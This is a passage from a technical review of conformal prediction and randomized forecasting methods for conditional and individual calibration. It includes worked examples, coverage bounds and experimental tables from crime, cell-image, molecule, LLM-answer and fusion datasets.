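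The balance applies to the calibration scores, and a regression with many coefficients fits those scores better than it fits new ones. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, coverage was noticeably too low with one coefficient for every 10 or 20 calibration cases.

### Including the new case in the fit

Gibbs and colleagues correct this by including the new case in the regression. Its score is unknown, so the method tries out possible values:

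1. Choose d functions of the input, such as an indicator for each group. The class consists of all weighted sums of these functions.
2. Pick a trial score for the new case.
3. Fit a margin from the class by minimizing the pinball loss over the n calibration scores and the trial score together.
4. Accept the trial score if it is no higher than the fitted margin at the new input.
5. Find the highest acceptable trial score, and report every outcome whose score is no higher than that.

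If the class contains only constants, the method is ordinary split conformal prediction. The search in step 5 is quick because any trial score below an acceptable one is also acceptable. For a short list of functions, most of the computation is a single regression on the calibration data, and the method updates that regression for each new case.

To see why the method works, suppose the trial score is the true one. The fit treats all n + 1 cases alike, so the balance between misses and covered outcomes holds across them for every weighting in the class. If the data are exchangeable, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the balance also holds for it on average. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α under every non-negative weighting in the class, for any distribution of the data.

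Coverage can be higher than 1 − α because a regression with d coefficients typically passes exactly through d scores, and the method counts these as covered. A randomized version removes the excess. The fit also gives each case a number η, which is −α if the score is below the margin, 1 − α if it is above, and something in between if it is exactly on the margin. The randomized version draws a number U uniformly between −α and 1 − α and accepts the trial score if its η is below U, which has probability 1 − α − η. For every weighting in the class, the weighted sum of η over the n + 1 cases is zero, so coverage under that weighting is exactly 1 − α.

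### How far coverage can exceed the target

For a list of groups, the version without randomization has coverage of at least 1 − α in each group G. If the scores have continuous distributions, coverage is also at most

1 − α + |G|/((n + 1)P(G)),

where |G| is the number of groups on the list and P(G) is the share of the population in the group. The extra term is roughly the number of groups divided by the number of calibration cases expected in this one. The table gives its value for a list of 20 groups.

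| Calibration cases | Group with 5% of cases | Group with 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

With 1,000 cases and a 90% target, the upper limit on coverage for the smaller group is 130%, which has no effect because coverage can't exceed 100%. With 10,000 cases, coverage in that group must be between 90% and 94%.

Both limits hold on average over possible calibration sets. With a particular set, true coverage in a group with 50 calibration scores would typically differ from the target by about 4 percentage points, even if the clinic calibrated that group separately.

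### Classes too rich for exact coverage

An analyst without a list of groups may want good coverage around every input. A kernel class allows this because it includes a smooth bump centred on each point. But the class is also flexible enough to fit every score exactly, which would make every interval infinite, so Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty equal to λ times the squared size of the flexible part of the margin.

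The penalty makes coverage inexact, but the size of the error can be estimated from the fit itself. For a bump centred on x, the estimated coverage is

1 − α − 2λg(x)/w(x),

where g(x) is the flexible part of the fitted margin at x, and w(x) is the average weight that the bump gives to the calibration cases. If λ = 0.005, g(x) = 2 and w(x) = 0.2, the estimate is 80% instead of 90%. Coverage is too low where the flexible part is positive because the penalty has kept the margin from rising far enough.

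Unlike the earlier checks, this estimate does not need separate test data, but it does require a large enough sample and some regularity conditions. It describes average coverage over a neighbourhood rather than coverage at x. Coverage stays nearly exact for functions the analyst leaves unpenalized, such as indicators for a few important groups.

### Tests on crime rates and cell images

Gibbs and colleagues first predicted violent crime rates in US communities from population size, unemployment, income, age and racial composition. They used 650 communities for training, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing, and repeated the experiment over 200 random splits, targeting 90% coverage. The function class included unpenalized terms for the percentages of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents and a penalized kernel term on all the features.

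Coverage was close to 90% both overall and with communities weighted by each of the four percentages, whereas split conformal prediction reached its target only overall. Coverage also improved in communities where a racial group's percentage was in the top half, top 30% or top 10%, although the class had no indicators for these subsets of communities.

The fit indicated that coverage was too low in communities with older populations and too high in those with high incomes. At two points examined closely, the estimates agreed well with coverage on the test data. But the neighbourhood around each point had an effective size of about 275 communities, or 40% of the test set, so the agreement is little evidence that the estimates are accurate in small areas of the feature space. Localized conformal prediction missed the target coverage by similar amounts around these points, but it does not estimate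 the size of the miss.

The task in the second experiment was to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells in a microscope image had received. The images came from 51 laboratory experiments on four types of cell. A network had been trained on 37 of these experiments, and the researchers divided images from the other 14 between fitting, calibration and testing.

New images are not labelled with their experiment, so the researchers trained a model to predict it and used the predicted probabilities as the functions in step 1. Coverage was then close to 90% for every experiment and cell type, whereas it varied widely under split conformal prediction. Results were nearly identical when the researchers instead used the main directions of variation in the network's features. The calibration and test images came from the same 14 experiments, so these results do not show how well the method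 would work on images from a new experiment.

### Groups that depend on the outcome or are hidden

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends group guarantees to overlapping groups that depend on both the features and the outcome. Membership can also be fractional, which helps when the group is unknown at prediction time. For example, a clinic that does not record smoking can use the probability that a patient smokes.

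The method fits one regression on the calibration data for all new cases, which takes less computation than refitting for each one. Its threshold can differ between candidate outcomes for the same patient. The guarantee holds with high probability for the calibration set used, but it allows coverage to fall below the target. The allowed error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2), the best possible, compared with n^(−1/4) in the earlier analysis by Jung, Noarov and colleagues. The bound can still be very loose. With 20 groups, 10,000 cases and a group holding 5% of them, one of its three terms alone allows an error of 0.53 at 95% confidence.

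The method did better in tests than this bound suggests. Bairaktari and colleagues predicted incomes in 31 US states, with 4,000 calibration cases per state. The method did not use the state of any test case, yet its coverage deviated least from the target on average across states. They also tested it on comments, with 16 overlapping groups defined by eight demographic attributes and by whether the comment was toxic. It did best once there were more than 500 calibration comments per group on average, but with 250, calibrating separately for toxic and non-toxic comments worked better.

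### Faster computation

The kernel version of the method by Gibbs and colleagues is slow because its search refits the regression for each trial score. *SpeedCP* (Liu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fitted coefficients change linearly with the trial score until some case reaches or leaves the margin. Its algorithm jumps between the trial scores where this happens instead of refitting.

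On simulated data, this took 22 seconds, while the original took 1,333 seconds. The table gives results for three sets of molecules, with run times in brackets.

| Method | QM9: set size | QM7b: set size | ESOL: set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original kernel method | 1.92 (1,531 s) | 1.45 (1,890 s) | 2.68 (625 s) |
| SpeedCP | 1.14 (31 s) | 0.90 (33 s) | 1.79 (15 s) |
| Split conformal prediction | 1.12 (under 0.01 s) | 1.00 (under 0.01 s) | 1.80 (under 0.01 s) |

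The paper attributes the narrower sets to a more exact solution, and SpeedCP also tunes the kernel width. The narrower sets do not come from a different guarantee, because both kernel methods minimize the same kind of penalized loss. SpeedCP's sets were about the same size as those of split conformal prediction, but their coverage was more even across regions of similar molecules.

### Limiting large errors in coverage

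A guarantee for a chosen class does not extend to neighbourhoods outside it. In *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, Lee and Ren (2025) instead draw neighbourhoods at random and guarantee that Mᵏ averages at most αᵏ, where M is the miscoverage in a random neighbourhood. Setting k = 1 and choosing neighbourhoods that represent the population evenly gives marginal coverage. A higher k penalizes large miscoverage more heavily.

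For k = 2, the method gives each random neighbourhood two calibration cases. The chance that both cases fall in the neighbourhood and both their intervals miss is proportional to M². Two outcomes at one input were enough to estimate a squared error earlier for the same reason. The method chooses the smallest threshold that keeps the weighted share of double misses, plus a small correction, at or below α².

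By Markov's inequality, the chance that M is at least ε is at most (α/ε)ᵏ. With α = 0.1 and k = 2, at least 75% of neighbourhoods have coverage above 80%. Limiting only the average (k = 1) would guarantee this for 50% of neighbourhoods, and k = 3 for 87.5%.

The method applies the same threshold to every input, so it can correct uneven coverage only by widening every interval. In the earlier clinic with easy and difficult patients, if each neighbourhood contained only one kind, the method would raise everyone's margin from 5.13 to 5.88. Coverage for difficult patients would rise from 80% to 86%, but easy patients already had 100%. A score that accounts for difficulty would reduce this unnecessary widening.

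### Changing the shape of the set

When the outcome consists of several numbers, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure, the prediction set may be an ellipse. Adjusting a threshold can enlarge the ellipse but cannot rotate it or change its proportions. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also chooses the shape during calibration.

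The method chooses the set with the smallest worst-case weighted coverage error. For each candidate set, it finds the function f that maximizes the average of f × (miss − α) − f², where "miss" is 1 if the set misses the outcome and 0 otherwise, and α is the target miss rate. If the miss rate at an input is α + e, the best value of f there is e/2, which contributes e²/4 to the average. With a rich enough class of functions, minimizing the worst case therefore minimizes the mean squared coverage error.

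The functions can use a variable that is available during calibration but hidden at prediction time, such as race. This works only to the extent that the features predict the variable, or if the variable has little effect on the prediction set needed. If easy and difficult patients had identical records, any interval based on the record would be the same for both.

The method is more flexible, but it replaces the count of misses with a smooth approximation, and its theorems bound the coverage error only up to unspecified constants. They therefore do not guarantee 90% coverage at a given sample size. With 20 overlapping groups, the bound can depend on as many as a million cells.

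### Answers from language models

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies the method of Gibbs and colleagues to language models. For each question, a language model samples several answers, and a separate verifier model gives each one a loss. The conformity score of a question is the lowest loss among its correct answers. The method predicts a threshold for this score and returns every answer whose loss is below it. The returned set is meant to contain at least one correct answer with probability 1 − α, so the guarantee does not apply to each answer or to each factual claim within it. If all the sampled answers are wrong, no threshold can produce a set that contains a correct one.

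The threshold depends on features of the question and its sampled answers. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the features are the average verifier loss over five answers and the square of that average. For TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the features combine verifier loss with how much the sampled answers vary, and divide the questions into two groups.

The table gives overall coverage, the lowest coverage in any group and the average number of answers returned by Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The shortened version drops all answers sampled after the best accepted one. The cautious version uses a slightly higher coverage target in case the calibration set is unrepresentative by chance.

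| Method | TriviaQA (target 70%) | GSM8K (target 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of answers | 73.4%, 55.9%, 1.00 | 96.4%, 86.5%, 1.00 |
| Same threshold for all | 69.5%, 49.3%, 0.90 | 95.1%, 79.9%, 4.73 |
| Learned threshold, no correction | 69.5%, 68.7%, 0.97 | 94.9%, 88.5%, 4.01 |
| Conformal, shortened | 68.4%, 62.8%, 0.88 | 94.8%, 88.5%, 2.35 |
| Conformal, cautious | 70.0%, 69.2%, 0.99 | 95.2%, 88.8%, 4.59 |

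Letting the threshold depend on the question raised the lowest group coverage by up to 20 percentage points. Almost all of this gain came from learning the threshold, since the uncorrected version did about as well as the cautious conformal one. The same held for image captions, where the lowest group coverage was 94.5% without the correction and 95.2% with the cautious version. On GSM8K, returning one answer per problem gave higher overall coverage than any other method, and its lowest group coverage was only about two points below the best.

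The shortened version can drop the only correct answer in the set, so the original theorem does not apply to it. On TriviaQA, its coverage was 76.2%, below the 80% target. The theorem for the cautious version holds for a given calibration set, but it guarantees coverage on average over all questions, not within each group.

The choice of features had a large effect on group coverage. On TriviaQA, the cautious version's lowest group coverage was 53.2% when the threshold depended only on the variation between answers, 57.4% when it depended only on the highest verifier loss, and 69.2% with the chosen combination. Ye and colleagues report the features that worked best, and on TriviaQA they measured group coverage over the same two groups the method used to set its threshold. Coverage could still be much lower for questions that are hard for some other reason.

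### Functions that nobody chose

This dependence on the analyst's choices is the main objection to the approach. As with multicalibration, errors can cancel within every group on the list. In the earlier example with four kinds of patient, suppose the standard deviation is instead 1 for under-60 non-smokers and over-60 smokers, and 4 for the other two. A margin of 5.13 for all patients then gives 90% coverage in every listed group, but 100% for the half of patients with the smaller standard deviation and 80% for the other half.

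Adding a fourth group, the over-60 smokers, would fix this. But with 30 yes-or-no features, including every pair would require 435 extra groups, for a total of 466 with the single features and the group of everyone. With 10,000 calibration cases, the limit on overcoverage in a group with a quarter of the population would then be 0.19, too large to be informative. When Gibbs and colleagues added irrelevant features in simulations, the intervals widened and the worst coverage error grew, although marginal coverage stayed close to its target.

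Including a continuous feature in the class does not guarantee coverage over ranges of that feature. For example, a class that contains age as a function guarantees coverage when patients are weighted by age, but not among patients over 60. The guarantee for covariate shifts also assumes that the distribution of outcomes at each input stays the same. If a new drug changes how patients with a given record respond, the intervals can fail even if the mix of patients stays the same.

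The analyst has to choose a class of functions because no method can cover every function, and this approach at least makes the choice explicit. Gibbs and colleagues recommend basing it on knowledge of the subject. They also suggest estimating coverage around each input and adding functions where it is poor. Doing so breaks the assumption that the analyst fixed the class in advance. They expect small adjustments to do little harm, but repeated ones could fit the class to chance patterns in the calibration data.

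## Randomizing the forecast

Most of the forecasters described so far always give the same forecast for the same record. Zhao and colleagues proved that no test can confirm individual calibration for such forecasters, and they propose randomizing the forecast. For each case, their forecaster draws a random number r, uniform between 0 and 1, and reports a distribution that depends on both x and r. Individual calibration then means that U, the outcome's position in the reported distribution, is uniform at every x when both the outcome and r can vary.

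### Erring high and low at the right rate

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is certain to fall by 12 mmHg. Any fixed, continuous forecast puts this outcome at the same quantile every time, so its calibration error for this patient is at least 1/4. A randomized forecaster can report a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 12 − 2Φ⁻¹(r), where Φ⁻¹(r) is the r-quantile of the standard normal distribution. The outcome is then always at the r-quantile of the forecast.

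| Draw (r) | Forecast mean | 90% range | Contains 12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 12.8 to 19.4 | No |
| 0.10 | 14.6 | 11.3 to 17.9 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 12.0 | 8.7 to 15.3 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 9.4 | 6.1 to 12.7 | Yes |
| 0.98 | 7.9 | 4.6 to 11.2 | No |

Over many draws, the forecast median is too high half of the time and the 90% range contains 12 in 90% of cases.

The idea also works when the forecaster has an imperfect model instead of knowing the outcome. Suppose the model predicts m, which is 5 mmHg away from the true fall, and the forecaster reports a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and mean m − σΦ⁻¹(r). The calibration error for this patient is then 0.26 if σ is 5, 0.14 if σ is 10, and 0.07 if σ is 20. The forecaster can reduce the error this way without knowing whether m is too high or too low. Zhao and colleagues describe this as trading bias for variance. But a larger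 σ also makes the forecast vaguer, and at σ = 20 the 90% range is 66 mmHg wide.

### A condition that data can check

F(y; x, r) is the forecast probability, given input x and random draw r, that the outcome is y or less. Zhao and colleagues replace individual calibration with a stricter requirement, that F(y; x, r) be uniform over the draws of r alone, with y fixed at the outcome that occurred. If F increases with r, a new draw gives a value at or below F(y; x, r) exactly when that draw is at or below r, which happens with probability r. Uniformity therefore requires that F(y; x, r) = r. An analyst can compute the gap |F(y; x, r) − r| from a single case.

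In practice, the condition has to allow some error. Suppose the gap is ε or more with probability at most δ, over all cases and draws. The following steps turn this into a statement about individual inputs:

1. At a given x, r is itself uniform. The calibration error there is therefore at most the average gap between U and r.
2. If the gap at x is ε or more with probability p(x), the average gap is at most ε + (1 − ε)p(x).
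3. Since p(x) averages at most δ over inputs, Markov's inequality limits how often it is large. The calibration error exceeds a chosen level ε′ > ε for at most a share δ(1 − ε)/(ε′ − ε) of inputs.

Cases held out of training give an estimate of δ. With probability at least 1 − γ, the true rate of large gaps is at most the observed rate plus √(ln(1/γ)/(2n)), where n is the number of cases. Suppose 1% of 10,000 held-out cases have a gap of 0.05 or more. Then, with 95% confidence, the true rate is at most about 2.2%, so the calibration error exceeds 0.2 for at most 14% of inputs.

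This check also works on frozen populations, in which each input has one fixed outcome. A forecaster that passes on the original population will also tend to pass on a frozen one, because the samples look the same. But passing now implies calibration on both, because r varies even where the outcome does not. Zhao and colleagues call individual calibration "stronger but unverifiable" for deterministic forecasters and "weaker but verifiable" for randomized ones. In their conference abstract, they wrote that individual calibration is possible "if and only if" the predictions are randomized. This is too strong, because a deterministic forecaster that happens to output the true distribution is individually calibrated. They removed the phrase from the published abstract.

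### Sharpness needs its own term

A useless forecaster that ignores the patient can pass the check. For every patient, it could report a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000 mmHg and a mean of 15 − 1,000Φ⁻¹(r). If all falls are between 0 and 30 mmHg, the gap is always below 0.01.

Zhao and colleagues therefore train a neural network on two terms at once. The network takes x and r as inputs and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. With f for the density of that distribution, the training loss is

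(1 − α) × average of |F(yᵢ; xᵢ, rᵢ) − rᵢ| − α × average of ln f(yᵢ; xᵢ, rᵢ).

The first term rewards calibration, and the second, the log likelihood, rewards putting high density on the outcome. Training draws a new r for each case at every step. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary likelihood training, and a small α puts most of the weight on calibration.

### Why noisy outcomes are a problem

The condition is sufficient for individual calibration but not necessary. A forecaster that ignores r and reports the true conditional distribution is perfectly calibrated at every input, but U and r are then independent, so the gap between them is 0.05 or more in 90% of cases. The average gap is 1/3, so the calibration term of the training loss penalizes the best possible forecast.

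For a given r, the condition requires F to be close to r at almost every outcome that can occur at x, so F must be nearly flat over that range. If the fall at some input can be anywhere from 0 to 30 mmHg and F is always within 0.05 of r, the forecast gives this range a probability of at most 10%, although every outcome lies in it.

The table shows how much sharpness is lost when outcomes at an input are normally distributed. It assumes the forecaster knows the correct mean m and again reports a normal distribution with mean m − σΦ⁻¹(r).

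| Average gap | Stated standard deviation (σ), as a multiple of the true one |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 |
| 0.02 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 23 |

If the features almost determine the outcome, these multiples do little harm. A stated standard deviation of 0.45 mmHg is still a sharp forecast when the true one is 0.1 mmHg, but the forecaster would have to state 36 mmHg when the true one is 8 mmHg.

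Randomization alone requires less widening than this. If outcomes have standard deviation s, a forecaster can add random error with standard deviation t to the correct mean, state a standard deviation of √(s² + t²), and be individually calibrated for any t. But confirming this requires knowing s at each input, and finding s is the original problem.

### Crime rates

Zhao and colleagues tested the method by predicting crime rates in US communities from features such as racial composition. They trained networks with different values of α and measured calibration on the worst-calibrated group containing a given share of the test data, such as 20%. They also measured it on the worst-calibrated of a set of interpretable groups. These groups were the halves formed by splitting the communities at the median of each feature, and the intersections of pairs of those halves.

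Smaller values of α almost always improved calibration on both kinds of group but worsened sharpness, measured by log likelihood and the average stated standard deviation. Recalibrating the finished forecasts with isotonic regression improved average calibration but did little for the worst groups. The interpretable groups with the worst calibration included some defined by racial composition and some by the percentage of immigrants.

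The interpretable groups provide the stronger evidence because they are defined by features, which does not favor randomization. A search that can choose any fifth of the test cases does favor it, because the search can pick the cases with the highest U. Even a perfect deterministic forecaster would then have an error of about 0.4, while averaging over repeated draws would lower a randomized forecaster's error.

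### Loans and customers who exploit mistakes

The second experiment simulates a bank that predicts each applicant's creditworthiness. Applicants qualify if their creditworthiness reaches a threshold. The bank gains 1 by approving a qualified applicant, loses 3 by approving an unqualified one, and gains nothing by refusing. It should therefore approve applicants whose forecast probability of being unqualified is below 25%.

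If the bank approves an unqualified applicant, the applicant's true score is below the threshold, and the forecast gives less than 25% probability to scores below the threshold. So U is below 0.25, which happens 25% of the time under calibration, and the bank therefore wrongly approves at most 25% of applicants. With average calibration, this limit holds only for the usual mix of applicants. If the only people who apply are those the bank wrongly approves, it loses 3 on each. With individual calibration, the 25% limit holds for each applicant, so the bank's expected loss is at most 0.75 per applicant, whoever applies.

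The limit is a share of applicants, not a share of approvals as Zhao and colleagues state. Suppose an applicant is certain to fall just short of the threshold and the forecast is wide. The bank approves this applicant whenever r is below about 0.25. If all applicants are like this, about a quarter of them get loans, and all the loans go to unqualified people. A qualified applicant just above the threshold also has only about a 25% chance of approval.

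In the simulation, the bank earned less with randomized forecasts than with ordinary ones when customers applied at random. When customers predicted the bank's mistakes and applied accordingly, it earned more with randomized forecasts, and fewer unqualified people applied.

### Bounds on decision losses

Zhao and colleagues also derive more general bounds for someone who chooses the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast. The losses must be non-negative and monotonic (the loss from each action either never rises or never falls as the outcome increases). Under average calibration, the probability that the actual loss is at least k times the forecast loss is at most 2/k. Under individual calibration, they state a bound of 1/k at every input. For k = 10, these bounds are 20% and 10%.

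The bounds come from comparing the forecast loss with the actual loss. If an action's loss falls as the outcome rises, every outcome at or below the real one has a loss at least as large as the actual loss. The forecast gives these outcomes probability U, so the forecast loss is at least U times the actual loss. The actual loss can therefore be k times the forecast loss only if U is at most 1/k. If the action's loss rises with the outcome, U must instead be at least 1 − 1/k. Each of these events has probability 1/k, and their probabilities add up to 2/k.

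The 1/k bound fails when some available actions have losses that rise with the outcome and others have losses that fall with it, because the choice of action then depends on r. Suppose the outcome is always 12. One action has a loss of 1 if the outcome is 12 or less, and another has a loss of 1 if it is 12 or more, so the actual loss is always 1. The forecast losses are r and 1 − r, and the decision maker picks the action with the smaller one, so the actual loss is at least k times the forecast loss with probability 2/k.

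If all the losses run in the same direction, as they do for the bank, average calibration also gives a bound of 1/k. Individual calibration does not tighten the bound, but it makes the bound hold at every input, so it still holds if the mix of applicants changes.

### What the random draw means for the person

A patient who receives a 90% range from a deterministic, individually calibrated forecaster can take it to mean that 90% of patients with the same record will have outcomes within that range. This reading can fail when the forecaster is randomized, because the 90% then comes partly or wholly from the random number generator. In the first example it comes wholly from the generator, since the patient's outcome was never uncertain.

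The calibration also depends on keeping r secret. If F(y; x, r) = r, the outcome is exactly the r-quantile of the forecast. Anyone who learns that r was 0.1 can look up the 10% quantile and find the outcome, 12. The closer a sharp forecaster comes to meeting this condition, the more accurately the r-quantile predicts the outcome, but a user who doesn't know r can't tell which quantile that is.

Asking for several forecasts and averaging them has a similar effect. In the example, the average over all draws is a normal distribution with mean 12 and standard deviation 2.83. The outcome is always at its median, so the average has a calibration error of 1/4. Yet it has a lower log loss than a single random forecast, 1.96 compared with 2.11. Averaging never makes the expected log score worse, so a user who wants accurate probabilities has good reason to undo the randomization.

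Two applicants with identical records can also receive different forecasts. One might draw r = 0.1 and get a loan while the other draws r = 0.9 and is refused. If the bank drew a new number for each attempt, an unqualified applicant with a 25% chance of approval would have a 68% chance of being approved at least once in four attempts.

Fixing the draw prevents this but makes the forecast deterministic. Noarov and Roth remove randomness from a multicalibrated predictor by dividing the inputs into cells and using one random number for everyone in a cell. This preserves calibration over the chosen groups, but not for a single person, because that person's draw no longer varies. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) addresses a related problem in classifiers, where an earlier method of removing randomness typically gave similar people very different predictions.

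### Randomization against an adversary

Randomized forecasts have a longer history in online prediction, where a forecaster makes a series of predictions and an adversary may choose the outcomes. An adversary that can predict every forecast can make it rain whenever the stated chance is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. V'yugin, in *On Calibration Error of Randomized Forecasting Algorithms*, describes a remedy that rounds each forecast at random, so that 34% might become 30% or 40%. This guarantees calibration up to an error set by the size of the rounding.

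Whether a forecaster needs to randomize depends on how calibration is measured. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that randomization is necessary for the average error to vanish over time under expected calibration error, which compares forecasts with outcomes separately at each stated value. Smooth calibration error instead changes only gradually as the forecasts change. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) bounds this error from below by a convex function of the forecasts, and replacing a forecaster's random draws with their average cannot increase that bound.

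*Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) compared randomly drawn forecasts with their average on numerical outcomes. The average was a strong baseline, but the paper presents the comparison as evidence for randomizing. These guarantees apply to long sequences of forecasts, so they do not show that any single forecast is right for its input.

### Replies and independent tests

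A useful forecaster that meets the checkable condition exists whenever point predictions are accurate enough. If a model is never off by more than b, a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 4b and a random mean, as above, has a gap below 0.1 in every case. It is informative if 4b is small compared with the overall spread of outcomes. This example addresses Liu and colleagues' objection that Zhao and colleagues show only that a useless forecaster meets the condition.

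Their other objection is that a flexible network can memorize each training outcome yᵢ and report a normal distribution with mean yᵢ − σΦ⁻¹(rᵢ). The calibration term is then zero, and the likelihood term improves without limit as σ shrinks. Ordinary likelihood training has the same weakness, and the check on new cases would reveal it, because with a tiny σ a new outcome almost always lies far out in one tail of the forecast, whatever r is.

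In *Beyond Pinball Loss*, Chung, Char and colleagues (2020) tested the method on eight standard data sets and on ten signals from a nuclear fusion device, each with 468 input features. The table compares the method with quantile regression and with their own loss, which combines average calibration and sharpness. Each cell gives the average calibration error in percentage points, followed by a measure of the forecast's width.

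| Data | Randomized forecasts | Quantile regression | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 5.2, 13.5 | 2.6, 13.4 | 2.0, 13.1 |
| Ship engines | 3.1, 63.0 | 9.7, 3.5 | 5.9, 3.0 |
| Robot arm | 6.6, 17.0 | 4.4, 11.4 | 3.5, 13.7 |
| Plasma current | 13.5, 9.0 | 3.2, 2.4 | 2.3, 3.8 |
| Plasma volume | 16.9, 3.9 | 5.8, 0.9 | 2.8, 1.2 |

On the ship engines, randomized forecasts were better calibrated than either alternative but about 20 times as wide. A method based on nearby errors did better on both measures, with a calibration error of 2.3 points and a width of 1.7. On all ten fusion signals, randomized forecasts had the worst average calibration of the four methods tested, and on nine they were also the widest. Chung and colleagues suspect that assuming outcomes are normally distributed caused this, because plasma behaves in complex random ways. The difficulty with noisy outcomes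 may also have contributed.

*Clarifying Trust of Materials Property Predictions using Neural Networks* (2023) applied Zhao and colleagues' method of measuring calibration on the worst group of each size to ordinary forecasts of materials properties. Multiplying all the error bars by a constant greatly improved average calibration but helped only mildly in the worst groups of the smallest sizes. *Panprediction* (2025) uses definitions of group calibration that average over a predictor's random draws, as Zhao and colleagues do, but only for a chosen collection of groups.

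Zhao and colleagues left open how to extend the method to classification. The randomized uniform check for outcomes with only a few values, which Resin and colleagues also use, randomizes the check instead of the forecast. This does not let a wrong forecast pass. For a yes-or-no outcome, U is uniform at an input only if the forecaster always states the true probability, so randomizing the stated probability cannot help the forecaster pass.

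Zhao and Ermon, two of the three researchers, soon proposed a different approach in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020). They accept that users generally cannot tell whether an individual forecast is reliable, and offer them insurance instead. Suppose a treatment is worth $10 to Alice if it works and costs her $2 if it does not, and the forecaster gives it a 50% chance of working. Alice expects to gain $4. She can guarantee that amount with a bet in which she pays the forecaster $6 if the treatment works and receives $6 if it does not.

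The bet is fair if the forecast is right, so a forecaster who believes the forecast should accept the bet. If the true chance is only 10%, the forecaster loses $4.80 on average, but Alice still gets her $4. Zhao and Ermon give an algorithm that adjusts the forecasts so that the forecaster's average loss over many bets shrinks towards zero, even if some users bet only to exploit its errors. Each user can then act as if the stated probability were correct, although the forecaster only has to break even over all the bets.
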